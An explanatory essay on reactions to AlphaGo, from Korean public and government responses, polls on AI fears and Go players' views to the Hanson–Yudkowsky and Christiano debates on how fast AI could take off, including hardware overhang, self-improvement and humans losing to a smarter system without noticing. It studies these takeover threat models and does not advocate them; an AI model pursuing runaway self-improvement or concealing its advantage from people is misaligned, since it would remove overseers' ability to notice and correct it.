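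Famous names can still help get politicians' attention. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, says it has briefed more than 70 British lawmakers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its account of those meetings, recommends showing lawmakers a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction together with its signatories, who include leading AI researchers and the heads of the main laboratories. Some lawmakers remark that "there's even Bill Gates". The British government's position has also moved since 2016. A later government paper on possible futures for AI in 2030 found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, while noting that many experts considered one highly unlikely.

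## How the public and Go players reacted

The coverage and the speeches are weak evidence of what most people thought, because newspapers can print warnings that their readers don't share. Interviews, polls and discussions among Go players, whose skill AlphaGo had surpassed, are better evidence.

### Interviews about the Lee Sedol match

For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Changhoon Oh and colleagues at Seoul National University interviewed 22 people to learn how their ideas about AI had changed as they followed AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The researchers looked for a mix of ages, sexes and occupations.

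The interviewees spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being. They gave it human qualities but also treated it as alien. They feared it would one day return as a threat to human existence. Oh and colleagues called the relationship between people and AI confrontational.

The interviewees did this "tacitly", meaning that the researchers inferred it from the way they talked. It may have been only a habit of speech. People swear at printers without believing that printers have minds, and a match with a named opponent and a running score encourages the same habit. The dread is harder to explain this way because it was more about the future than the match.

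Accounts from that week suggest that the mood rose and fell with Lee's results. The leading professionals, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory, according to a memo that Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia wrote after the second game. After the first game, a Korean newspaper's Go reporter described a "very gloomy" night on which many people drank. The blogger Irpan (2016) collected online comments ranging from "Go is dead, RIP" to "No wonder Stephen Hawking warned us about artificial intelligence", and replied that one game was no reason to predict a 5–0 result, let alone general AI within a few years. By the end of the second game Lee was "nearly speechless". He gained many new admirers when he won the fourth, although AlphaGo still led 3–1.

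Twenty-two interviews can show that some people thought a certain way, but not how common that thinking was. Even if the researchers had picked the 22 at random, a view that half of them expressed could be held by anywhere from about 29% to 71% of the population. A view that one person in twenty holds would have had a one-in-three chance of not coming up. The match may also not have caused the dread. Some interviewees could have picked it up earlier from films or from Hawking's 2014 BBC interview, which Oh and colleagues cite.

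### The "AlphaGo shock" in South Korea

South Koreans called the effect of the match the "AlphaGo shock". Google reported that crowds watched the games in the streets of Seoul and that sales of Go boards jumped, though it had an interest in saying so. People had long thought machines could not master Go, and Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, described the match as the first time all of Korean society saw the power of AI for itself.

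Some of the reaction was fearful. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeated a Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI. Gizmodo relayed a New Scientist report that the result had people wondering what would be left for humans to do. A late-April column in a Seoul newspaper, republished by the university UNIST, cited Descartes and Pascal, who had found human dignity in thought. The columnist no longer felt sure that only humans could think, and recommended literature and the arts, reasoning that only people have feelings.

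The South Korean government's reaction focused on industry. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced about $860 million for AI by 2020. She called AI a possible "blessing for human society" and said the country was "ironically lucky" to have learned its importance "before it is too late", according to a *Nature* report quoted in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* presented the funding as a defence against the machines, nearly the opposite of what Park had said. The *Nature* report also described widespread public concern about what AI could do, and a spate of headlines about fears that South Korea was falling behind in a crucial industry.

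Officials can hardly have planned spending on that scale in two days. The match probably sped up plans ministries were already preparing, or gave them a better argument for those plans. Korean AI researchers told *Nature* that the plan was short-sighted and a "knee-jerk reaction", in a passage quoted by the Korean blogger Mazdah (2016). One professor, who asked for anonymity, regretted that most of the money would go to companies instead of universities. Mazdah added that ordinary Koreans seemed more worried than hopeful about the plan.

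Park also called AI "the fourth industrial revolution". The World Economic Forum had promoted this phrase at Davos that January as a name for the changes it expected from AI, robotics and connected devices, after the earlier revolutions of steam, electricity and computing. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, credited the match with making both the phrase and the term "artificial intelligence" familiar to ordinary Koreans. In December 2016 the government issued a long-term plan for an "intelligent information society" in response to this revolution.

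Maeng argued that "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" were useful because they were vague, so people with different aims could use them to build support for AI without agreeing on what they meant. For example, a minister might have been thinking about export earnings while a clerk who heard the same speech worried about being laid off, and both could conclude that the country had to do something.

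People therefore feared job losses, national decline and loss of control over AI. No survey from those weeks shows which fear was most common, but politicians and much of the press talked about national decline, while loss of control is clearest in the interviews by Oh and colleagues. Kim (2017), in *알파고 사례 연구* ("A Case Study of AlphaGo"), recorded questions about all of these fears, including who would be responsible for a machine's actions, whether people could control it and whose work it would replace. Only the fear of national decline had much visible effect on policy. The government responded by paying companies to build AI faster, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had mainly feared losing control of the machines.

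### What the polls asked

The British Science Association published a poll during the match. In *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) summarised it as showing that 60% of the public feared AI would take over jobs and 36% feared it would destroy humanity. The association's own headline, which Oh and colleagues list in their references under 2015, was a little milder, with one in three people believing the rise of AI was "a threat to humanity". Pollsters probably did most or all of their questioning before AlphaGo beat Lee.

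In the first half of May 2017, shortly before AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,135 American adults for its report *Automation in Everyday Life*. It asked how worried and how enthusiastic they were about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs; 72% were worried and 33% were enthusiastic. The other main questions were about driverless cars, robot carers and software that selects job applicants, so the results don't measure fear of superintelligence.

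In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about more advanced AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines being able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each, and asked respondents what overall effect they expected it to have on humanity in the long run. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 34% expected a harmful effect, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. More than a quarter expected a good effect, including 5% of all respondents who expected an extremely good one, and 18% didn't know.

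The British figure of 36% and the American figure of 12% differ partly because the polls asked different questions, though both seem to measure fear that AI might end humanity. The British poll asked whether AI is a threat to humanity, while the American poll asked what effect people expect it to have. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe people out can truthfully call it a threat. But she would probably expect an effect better than "extremely bad", because she thinks extinction unlikely, so she would count as frightened only in the British poll. The different countries and the two years between the polls may also matter, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to wording alone. Still, a journalist could have made the public look frightened or calm by choosing which figure to quote.

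People's answers differ again when they can use their own words. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) asked about 10,000 people in eight countries to describe their feelings about AI. The researchers classed the answers of 22.7% as worrying, and worry was the most common feeling in the United States, Canada and Australia. South Korean respondents were the least likely to express excitement, at 6%, and some wrote about self-driving cars and a convenient daily life.

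GovAI also asked when HLMI would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers with the method used in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast reached 50% in 2026. The researchers' forecast did not reach 50% until 2061, but their survey used a stricter definition, under which machines had to beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definition explained such a large gap. In a July 2017 pilot survey, they had asked Americans about AI with the intelligence of an average person, and the median answer was still a 44% chance by 2027.

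The survey doesn't show that AlphaGo led people to give these early dates, because no earlier poll had used the same question and Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Some respondents who answered near 50% may also have meant that they had no idea. The 195 respondents with computing or engineering degrees gave almost the same median for 2028 (50%) but a lower one for 2068 (73%).

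The survey does show that many Americans gave at least even odds to the second of the four claims set out at the start, that human-level AI is near. Fewer expected harm from it. None of these polls included a question about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, so they don't measure public belief in a rapid takeoff.

By 2025 most people had used AI. In a Pew survey that June, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life", up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew asked the same question in 24 other countries that year. South Korea had the lowest share of people who were mainly concerned, 16%, so the AlphaGo shock of 2016 had not left Koreans unusually worried about AI nine years later.

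### Go players before and after the defeat

Fan Hui had expected to win his match against AlphaGo in October 2015. "Losing was very hard," he told *Nature*, in an interview that *Scientific American* reprinted. He had changed his strategy after the first game and fought more, but still lost.

Other players were less impressed by Fan's defeat. Minocher read 837 posts from 2016 to 2020 with "AlphaGo" in the title on r/baduk, a Reddit forum named after the Korean word for Go, and the American Go Association's monthly newsletters. Although *Nature* had announced in January 2016 that Google's algorithm had mastered the game, players generally thought that Fan was not the opponent who mattered, and both amateurs and professionals doubted that the program would beat Lee.

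Go players had good grounds for expecting Lee to win, since DeepMind's own results put the version that beat Fan well below Lee's level. But they badly underestimated how fast the program would improve. DeepMind had five months to work on it, and the version that played in Seoul had more powerful hardware and professional games in its training data.

Ke Jie also underestimated AlphaGo in public, writing on social media after Lee lost that it "can't defeat me". The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that his following on Weibo, a Chinese social network, grew from 18,000 to 420,000 in less than a week. The following winter, Ke was among the professionals who lost online to AlphaGo Master. Fortune (2017) reports that another player who ran into him afterwards found him "just repeating 'it's too strong'". One professional wondered what to do when you discover that "your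 previous awareness, cognition and choices are all wrong".

Players felt this distress about their life's work alongside a good deal of curiosity. Ouweleen (2016), in *AlphaGo and the future of go*, interviewed leading European players five months after the Seoul match. One of them told the European Go Federation that curiosity about what the game is really about outweighed the sadness. The same player was rather disappointed by the games, none of which had been close enough at the end to need counting. *Learning to Play* also describes some melancholy among Go players, but mostly enthusiasm for the new style of play.

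On r/baduk, a user asked, "What can AlphaGo do for the game?" and whether programs would ever explain why a move was good, beyond giving a percentage chance of winning. Minocher reports that the most popular reply suggested analysing endgames, composing practice problems and helping amateurs review their own games. Others pointed out that AlphaGo had not "solved" Go, and that even a program that beat everyone would provide only the best play available, as top professionals already did. When a later poster complained that AI had spoiled the game, someone replied that the two best chess programs had very different styles, so greater strength had not reduced chess to a single correct way of playing.

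These questions differ from those in the polls, which were about jobs, extinction and dates. This is partly because pollsters chose what to ask the public, while players raised their own questions on a forum devoted to Go. Minocher also interpreted the posts without counting how many took each view, and the forum's users were mostly English-speaking and North American. Still, players had a use for the program that other people lacked, and they knew enough to recognize the limits of its skill. Knowing Go gave them no special insight into whether AI in general was about to become dangerous, and they rarely claimed any in the posts that Minocher describes.

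After the Seoul match, the Korean Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank. *Nature*'s editorial had said that intuitive machines would require faith, and Minocher contrasts this with the association's award. The association could judge AlphaGo by the match result and by the many commentaries in which professionals had tried to explain the program's moves.

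### Leela Zero

Players couldn't use AlphaGo because DeepMind published its methods and some of its games but never released the program or the trained network. On 20 October 2017, days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a programmer who had already written a Go program called Leela, wrote an open letter about copying AlphaGo Zero.

The method was public, but computing power was the obstacle to reproducing it. DeepMind had generated 29 million practice games at about 0.4 seconds a move, while an ordinary computer would need about 9.3 seconds a move. Pascutto estimated that, at roughly 200 moves a game, generating as many games on one ordinary computer would take about 54 billion seconds, or 1,700 years. He proposed spreading the work over many machines.

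Volunteers ran the program, Leela Zero, on their own computers and sent the games it played against itself to a central server. Pascutto's project used these games to train new versions of the network, then tested each new version against the current best and kept it if it won clearly enough. Minocher reports that Leela Zero had played 21,219,288 training games and 1,264,007 test matches by the time the project shut down the server on 15 February 2021. Fifty-nine people had contributed code, and many more had lent their computers.

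Minocher presents Leela Zero as a form of resistance, in which players rebuilt a technology that DeepMind had kept from them. They did rebuild it, but they relied on DeepMind's published method, and many of the volunteers may simply have wanted a strong program to practise with.

Professional players made better decisions only if they had access to AI, according to Shin and colleagues (2021), whose study Minocher cites. The study examined 1.3 million moves and compared players who could train with AI with those who couldn't because they were doing South Korea's compulsory military service. The improvement came after open programs let players inspect the AI's evaluations, not after AlphaGo's games had shown them only its moves. Players also did more than copy the AI. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average been worse than established ones, and afterwards they were better, according to Scientific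 American.

Wang and colleagues (2023) described a style of play that defeats a leading Go program, even though amateurs can easily cope with it. A program can therefore be superhuman in ordinary games and still have a weakness that a beginner would notice.

### From shock to routine

In *When AI Becomes Routine*, Kwak (2026) traced what happened to the shock in Korean Go broadcasts, using 609 videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours in all. Kwak searched the transcripts for sentences that named AI or used its measurements, such as the estimated chance of winning. In a sample of broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a graph of the AI's evaluation was on screen about 98% of the time, but only 2.63% of sentences in the late period mentioned AI or its figures. Commentators kept quoting the winning percentages but increasingly didn't say that they came from AI.

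Kwak takes this as a sign that AI has become an ordinary part of the game. Kwak also sees a drawback, because viewers are less likely to question a number if nobody mentions that a machine produced it. Kwak acknowledges another possible explanation, that commentators may avoid describing a graphic the audience can already see.

Lee Sedol never became as comfortable with it. He retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". He accepts that AlphaGo found moves that people had missed because of convention, but thinks its effect on Go has been bad. In an interview summarised in Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he said that players once searched for the best path themselves, but that Go is now "a game with a predetermined answer" in which success depends on how closely one studies AI. He now lectures to prepare others for the same experience.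 "It may not be a happy ending," he told students and parents at an education fair in Seoul, as The Decoder reported. He fears that people will stop valuing creativity and originality, and has advised his daughter to study something that AI can't easily replace.

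## The argument over whether AlphaGo pointed to a rapid takeoff

Few Go players claimed to know what AlphaGo meant for AI in general, but a small circle of bloggers had been arguing about the speed of a takeoff since 2008. They wrote mostly on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, and on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI founded in 2009. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed the same questions on Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten. Tim Urban reached far more people in January 2015, when he retold much of Bostrom's argument on Wait But Why, his blog of long explainers illustrated with stick figures. The essay came out a year before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, so some of its readers probably already had an intelligence explosion in mind when they followed the Seoul match.

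Elsewhere online, people mostly asked whether general AI was now close. On the day of the Fan Hui announcement, a user in MetaFilter's *Tic-Tac-Toe, 1952; Checkers, 1994; Chess, 1997; Go, 2016* (2016) wrote that it suddenly didn't look "all that far away" and might need only one or two more breakthroughs. In March, David Rostcheck titled a post on Singularity Weblog "Did DeepMind Just Solve Intelligence?!" Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the institute that fewer breakthroughs might remain than people had believed, because AlphaGo had got so far by combining known techniques. These remarks are about how near human-level AI is and are compatible with a takeoff that lasts fifty years, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the takeoff itself.

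### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length in posts on Overcoming Bias, where both then wrote. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else. He called this "foom". Hanson agreed that intelligent machines could make the economy grow much faster, but he expected many machines and firms to grow together, buying from and copying one another, so that no single system would get far ahead of the rest. They debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and MIRI published the whole exchange as a book in 2013.

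*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate written about fifteen years after it began, identifies several questions on which the speed of a takeoff depends, including what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mainly "architecture", the mind's basic design. In his view, people outcompete chimpanzees because their brains have a better design, and another slight improvement could bring another leap. Hanson thought it was mainly "content", the knowledge and skills that societies accumulate over generations. He argued that if someone improved a few people's brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. Takeoff would be slower if an AI needed to acquire most of what civilisation knows than if it needed only a better design, which it might get overnight.

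Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how easily AI projects could copy each other's improvements. Hanson expected AI designs to converge on a standard, as car designs did, after which one firm's improvement would soon help the others. Yudkowsky expected designs to stay so different that an improvement would benefit only the AI that made it. He also thought computing power mattered little. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, which would mean an AI could become vastly smarter without more hardware.

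### What Yudkowsky saw in AlphaGo

Yudkowsky first used AlphaGo as evidence during the Seoul match. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) repeated his joke that it had taken five months to get from "landing one person on Mars to Mars being overpopulated". Five months separated AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui from those against Lee.

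Yudkowsky also suggested why professionals had thought the early games were close. AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it may have been far ahead while the board looked even. He called this an accidental illustration of how people might lose to a smarter opponent without noticing until the end. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game with some plainly bad moves, he added a note saying that the loss partly invalidated his account, and he described the program as "superhuman with bugs".

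He made the fuller argument in an October 2017 post, later republished by MIRI, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself. The post points out that Go players had spent centuries working out openings and tactics and teaching them to children. If Hanson was right about content, it should have been hard for a program to play well without this knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero played better without it.

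Yudkowsky then argued that DeepMind's lead did not fit Hanson's picture of an economy in which firms supply each other with specialised parts. AlphaGo Zero had hardly any such parts, and DeepMind had pulled ahead with one neural network and a search procedure. If nobody else could build the same thing, he wrote, either Google had chips that others lacked or DeepMind was unusually good at using ideas that were already public.

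Yudkowsky's last point was about speed. In about two years, Go had changed from a game in which "nobody has come close to winning against a professional" to one in which programs were too strong for human opponents to be of interest, and no program had redesigned itself in that time. Most of his case in 2008 had rested on self-improvement, but he now argued that something resembling foom could happen without it.

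Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He also said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took the lost bet to mean that reality was even further from Robin Hanson's position than he was. That may be so, but then AlphaGo can't also count as a successful prediction for his theory. It gave him, and everyone else who had underestimated it, a reason to raise their estimates of how fast AI can advance.

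### Hanson's reply and the comments on it

Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical models. He praised DeepMind for AlphaGo Zero but saw it as one more such tool. Most practical software, he argued, combines tools in complicated ways, and managing that complication is usually the hard part. A foom would require one last simple tool that, with a few obvious additions, could do nearly every job in the economy. Hanson doubted this, though he admitted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong. He thought a single narrow program was weak evidence either way, and that the best evidence would come from broad and capable systems, of which the human brain was arguably the only one so far.

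The best objection from the LessWrong comments was that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a combination of tools instead of adding one more. Earlier game programs were complicated combinations of the sort Hanson described, and a single tool had now beaten them. If that kept happening, complexity might be only a stage in AI's development. The same commenter observed that neural networks had already had a similar effect in image recognition and Atari games, so Go was perhaps the third or fourth case.

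Hanson replied with an analogy to terrorism. A large attack is evidence that attacks are getting worse, but each earlier day without one was slight evidence of the opposite, and a fair assessment includes both. The same applies to a field in which most problems are solved slowly and one is occasionally solved all at once. This rule about evidence is right, but it doesn't determine which side the total evidence favors, and neither man had added it up.

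Other comments raised stronger objections to Yudkowsky's argument. One person argued that the whole apparatus of people, search and practice behind AlphaGo is general, but the trained network it produced plays only one game. Another pointed out that Go is easy to simulate, while physicists struggle to simulate even simple systems of atoms.

AlphaGo Zero replaced human knowledge of Go with an enormous amount of experience. In its first three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000, less than a twentieth as many. The program could gain this experience quickly because a computer can play a game of Go much faster than people can. A program that had to learn from clinical trials or from building factories would have to wait for the results, however fast it could think. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. He challenged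 Hanson's side to state outright that the real world contains facts that even a very fast mind can't learn quickly, since everyone's safety would then depend on that being true.

When somebody asked what would change people's minds, a reader who leaned towards Hanson named a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the most relevant kind of evidence.

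### How much of the jump was hardware

Just before the Seoul match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asked how large AlphaGo's jump was. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) reviewed DeepMind's published results and found that much of the improvement came from computing power.

The results use Elo ratings, which turn a gap between two players into an expected score. If the stronger player leads by d points, then

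E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or about three wins in four. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, it rated about 2,200, only slightly above the best existing programs. With 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, it rated well over 3,000. Taking the gap as 800 points,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)) = 0.99

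AlphaGo on the large cluster would be expected to win 99 games in 100 against the same program on the small machine. The extra hardware, with no change in the method, made a difference as large as the gap between an amateur and a professional.

Rival programs had far fewer resources. The commercial program Zen and Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone ran on a few dozen processors at most, as far as Brundage could find, and one or two people at Facebook had built its program, darkforest. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 and a large set of human games. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) makes the same point about hardware and data. Zen and darkforest were also improving quickly in the months before AlphaGo, because their makers had started to use neural networks too. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo would probably have outperformed earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison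 suggested.

Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's later improvement. Brundage's chart put Lee at around 3,500. If the version that beat Fan Hui rated 3,100, the formula gives it only a 9% chance in each game against Lee, which roughly matches the view of the professionals who expected Lee to win. Five months later AlphaGo beat him in four games out of five. An 80% chance of winning each game corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so the program had apparently gained some 640 points. Five games are too few to fix a rating, but DeepMind later published figures of 3,144 and 3,739 for the two versions, a gain of about 600. AlphaGo Zero then beat all its predecessors using four of Google's specialised chips, whereas the version that beat Lee had used 48. Better methods must account for most of that improvement. But training AlphaGo Zero still took millions of practice games, which few other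 organisations could have afforded to generate.

Brundage's analysis suggests that a jump due to money and hardware can still be relevant to takeoff. Hardware had taken one program almost all the way from amateur to professional level, which suggested to him that the range of human skill is fairly narrow. If DeepMind had tried the same method ten or twenty years later, on the computers of that time, it might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. People who write about takeoff call this a "hardware overhang", meaning computing power that already exists when somebody finds a method that can use it. An overhang could make AI advance suddenly without any self-improvement.

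### What forecasters had expected

People often claimed that experts had thought such a win was ten years away, and Coulom had told Wired so. But Brundage knew of no proper survey behind the claim, and he found several people who had expected the win sooner. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. At a meeting around the same time, specialists in game AI had agreed that a concerted effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress.

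The best forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes Go programs. In 2011 he extended the trend in their strength in a straight line and predicted that they would surpass the best humans in four years. He was off by one year. Progress slowed after 2011, so the same method applied in early 2015 would have given a later date, and Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of that trend. A forecaster who knew that a large company was about to spend heavily on the problem should have predicted an earlier date than the trend implied.

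Yudkowsky's figure of two years also depends on where he started counting. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counted thirty years from 1987, by which time programs had reached the level of a human beginner, to 2017. One LessWrong commenter noted that Zen was already better than the vast majority of hobbyists in 2011, and that by 2014 it was good enough to help people train for their professional qualification. Counting from 2011, the progress took about five years. Yudkowsky counted from when programs began to threaten professionals, which leaves out most of the progress but includes the part that surprised people.

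AI Impacts (2015), a research project led by Katja Grace, has studied how often technologies jump in this way. Its researchers extend the past trend in some measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and calculate how many years of ordinary progress a new invention delivered at once. They call a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals a hundred. *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports 88 substantial jumps across 38 trends, with at least one in 20 of the trends. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight but no clear jump in energy per dollar, so the size of a jump can depend heavily on the measure.

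The researchers mostly picked cases that already looked sudden, so their results do not imply that half of all technologies behave like this. Neither of the two finished AI cases showed a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the boom in neural networks, fell short of one in image recognition, though its trend rested on only two years of earlier data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump larger than four years between 1984 and 2018. Go is not among the finished cases, but if Brundage's "few years" is about right, AlphaGo's win would also be less than a ten-year jump.

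AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a different claim, that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of one system to play several games. The researchers had not investigated this claim, but said such a jump would raise their estimate of further jumps only if people had already been working on that ability. Otherwise AlphaZero would be like the first roller coaster, which set a record only for roller coasters.

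### Christiano's slower takeoff

By 2018 Paul Christiano had replaced Hanson as the main critic of a sudden takeoff. Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. Unlike Hanson, he assumed that machine learning could lead to very powerful AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. He concluded that an AI that can nearly transform the world should come before one that can, and that people will notice the earlier one.

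Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* put the dispute in testable form. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles in about 25 years. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff includes several years of growth faster than any large country has ever sustained. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

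"Slow" is therefore a misleading word for this kind of takeoff, which most newspaper readers would call rapid. The researcher Tom Davidson modelled it, with AI gradually doing more of the work of AI research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that the model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by their value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is also continuous.

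Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question online in late 2021, and AlphaGo was one of Yudkowsky's main examples. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's answer that few people had been working seriously on Go, so one well-funded team could leap ahead. In a crowded and lucrative field, he argued, rivals fill in the intermediate steps. He expected AI to be very crowded by the time it became transformative.

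Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. By one estimate, the previous method would have needed four times as many. Yudkowsky thought that this contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano did not find the gain startling, because he guessed that the field had improved twofold the year before and fourfold the year before that, and few people had been trying for that record. He said that he would be really surprised if such a paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient for useful robots, and that a large commercial success from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

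Yudkowsky was unimpressed, because he thought the research that leads to general AI might be just as neglected until shortly before it works. That is possible, but if Christiano is right about crowding, the leap in Go is evidence about the economics of computer Go in 2015, when a team of fifteen was enormous. To infer a similar leap in general AI, one has to believe that the most valuable technology in the world will attract as little competition as a board game did. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2016, because AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

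Their deeper disagreement was about self-improvement. Christiano held that an AI that is great at improving AI will come after one that is mediocre at it, so progress will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny change in a system can make a huge difference to the result, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a chain reaction leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if the figure is 1.001, it grows. After 10,000 rounds, the first reactor has less than a ten-thousandth of the neutrons it started with, and the second has about 22,000 times as many. Alexander wasn't persuaded, since an AI's discoveries don't decay as neutrons do, and even a weak AI can save a human researcher some time.

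Alexander awarded the debate to Christiano but noted that it had moved some readers towards Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's slow takeoff had fallen by about four points, to 69%. The two debaters had trouble finding anything to bet on because both expected the near future to look ordinary. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano finally gave 8%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard. Using 16% and 8%, this result doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Alexander had advised readers to "update a little towards Eliezer" if it happened, which is about right, because different forecasts for a single contest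 provide only limited evidence about takeoff.

### Whose predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight lead overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a vast database of hand-written facts that Hanson had thought promising, would fail, and that AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. But he had dismissed the importance of computing power, which drove much of the progress of the following decade. Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading systems came to use one kind of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement made for one purpose often helped with many others.

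On the importance of human knowledge, the review treats AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky and large language models as possibly stronger evidence for Hanson. Developers train these models on a large share of everything people have written. The review also points to AlphaStar's reliance on human games. (It says the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 player, which is a mistake: that program learned by playing itself.)

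Language models support Yudkowsky's position better on another point. They are simple in design and do many things, and they have become more capable mainly by growing larger. That looks a lot like the record of rising ability without rising complexity that Hanson accepted as relevant evidence in 2017. Yudkowsky has said that he predicted it, but the reviewer searched the text of the debate and couldn't find a clear statement of that prediction. Some readers disputed the reviewer's other verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky had won on copying, because the only way to transfer knowledge between two language models is still to train one on the other's output.

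In a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that AlphaZero and the success of deep learning had shifted his views a lot. In 2008 he had concentrated on self-improvement as the way past Hanson's objections, and had missed the more mundane possibility that labs could get results by using thousands of chips on a problem. He did not think this refuted his argument about self-improvement, which concerned a later stage. Ngo replied that anyone who had known in 2008 that such a surprise was coming should have put less weight on self-improvement as the key to the subject. AlphaGo supports Ngo here, because its fast progress came from people, chips and a good idea. It did not address how an AI might affect its own development.

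### When AI helps with AI research

Alexander's example of a weak AI that saves researchers time was Codex, an OpenAI program that helps people write computer code. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that it had probably made AI research a little easier without bringing superintelligence within days. He read Christiano as saying that AI had therefore already begun to improve AI, and that each breakthrough would need less human work than the last until it needed none. A sudden takeoff would instead require a gap between tools that help a little and superintelligence, in which better tools add nothing. Alexander saw no particular evidence of such a gap.

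Even a tool that wrote most of a laboratory's code could leave the pace of research unchanged. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of the time spent on a project and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 76% as long as before, but if the remaining problems have become harder and require a third more work, research moves no faster. In the terms of Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance has risen as much as optimization power.

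Christiano's theory predicts a period in which AI helps with AI research to a real but limited extent. Yudkowsky's theory allows for one too, just as a nuclear reactor looks quiet when it is slightly below the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction. The theories differ over how long this period lasts and how it ends. Yudkowsky, by analogy with human evolution, suggested that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself within a month. Steady progress up to that point would fit either theory.

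## Surveys of AI researchers on takeoff and risk

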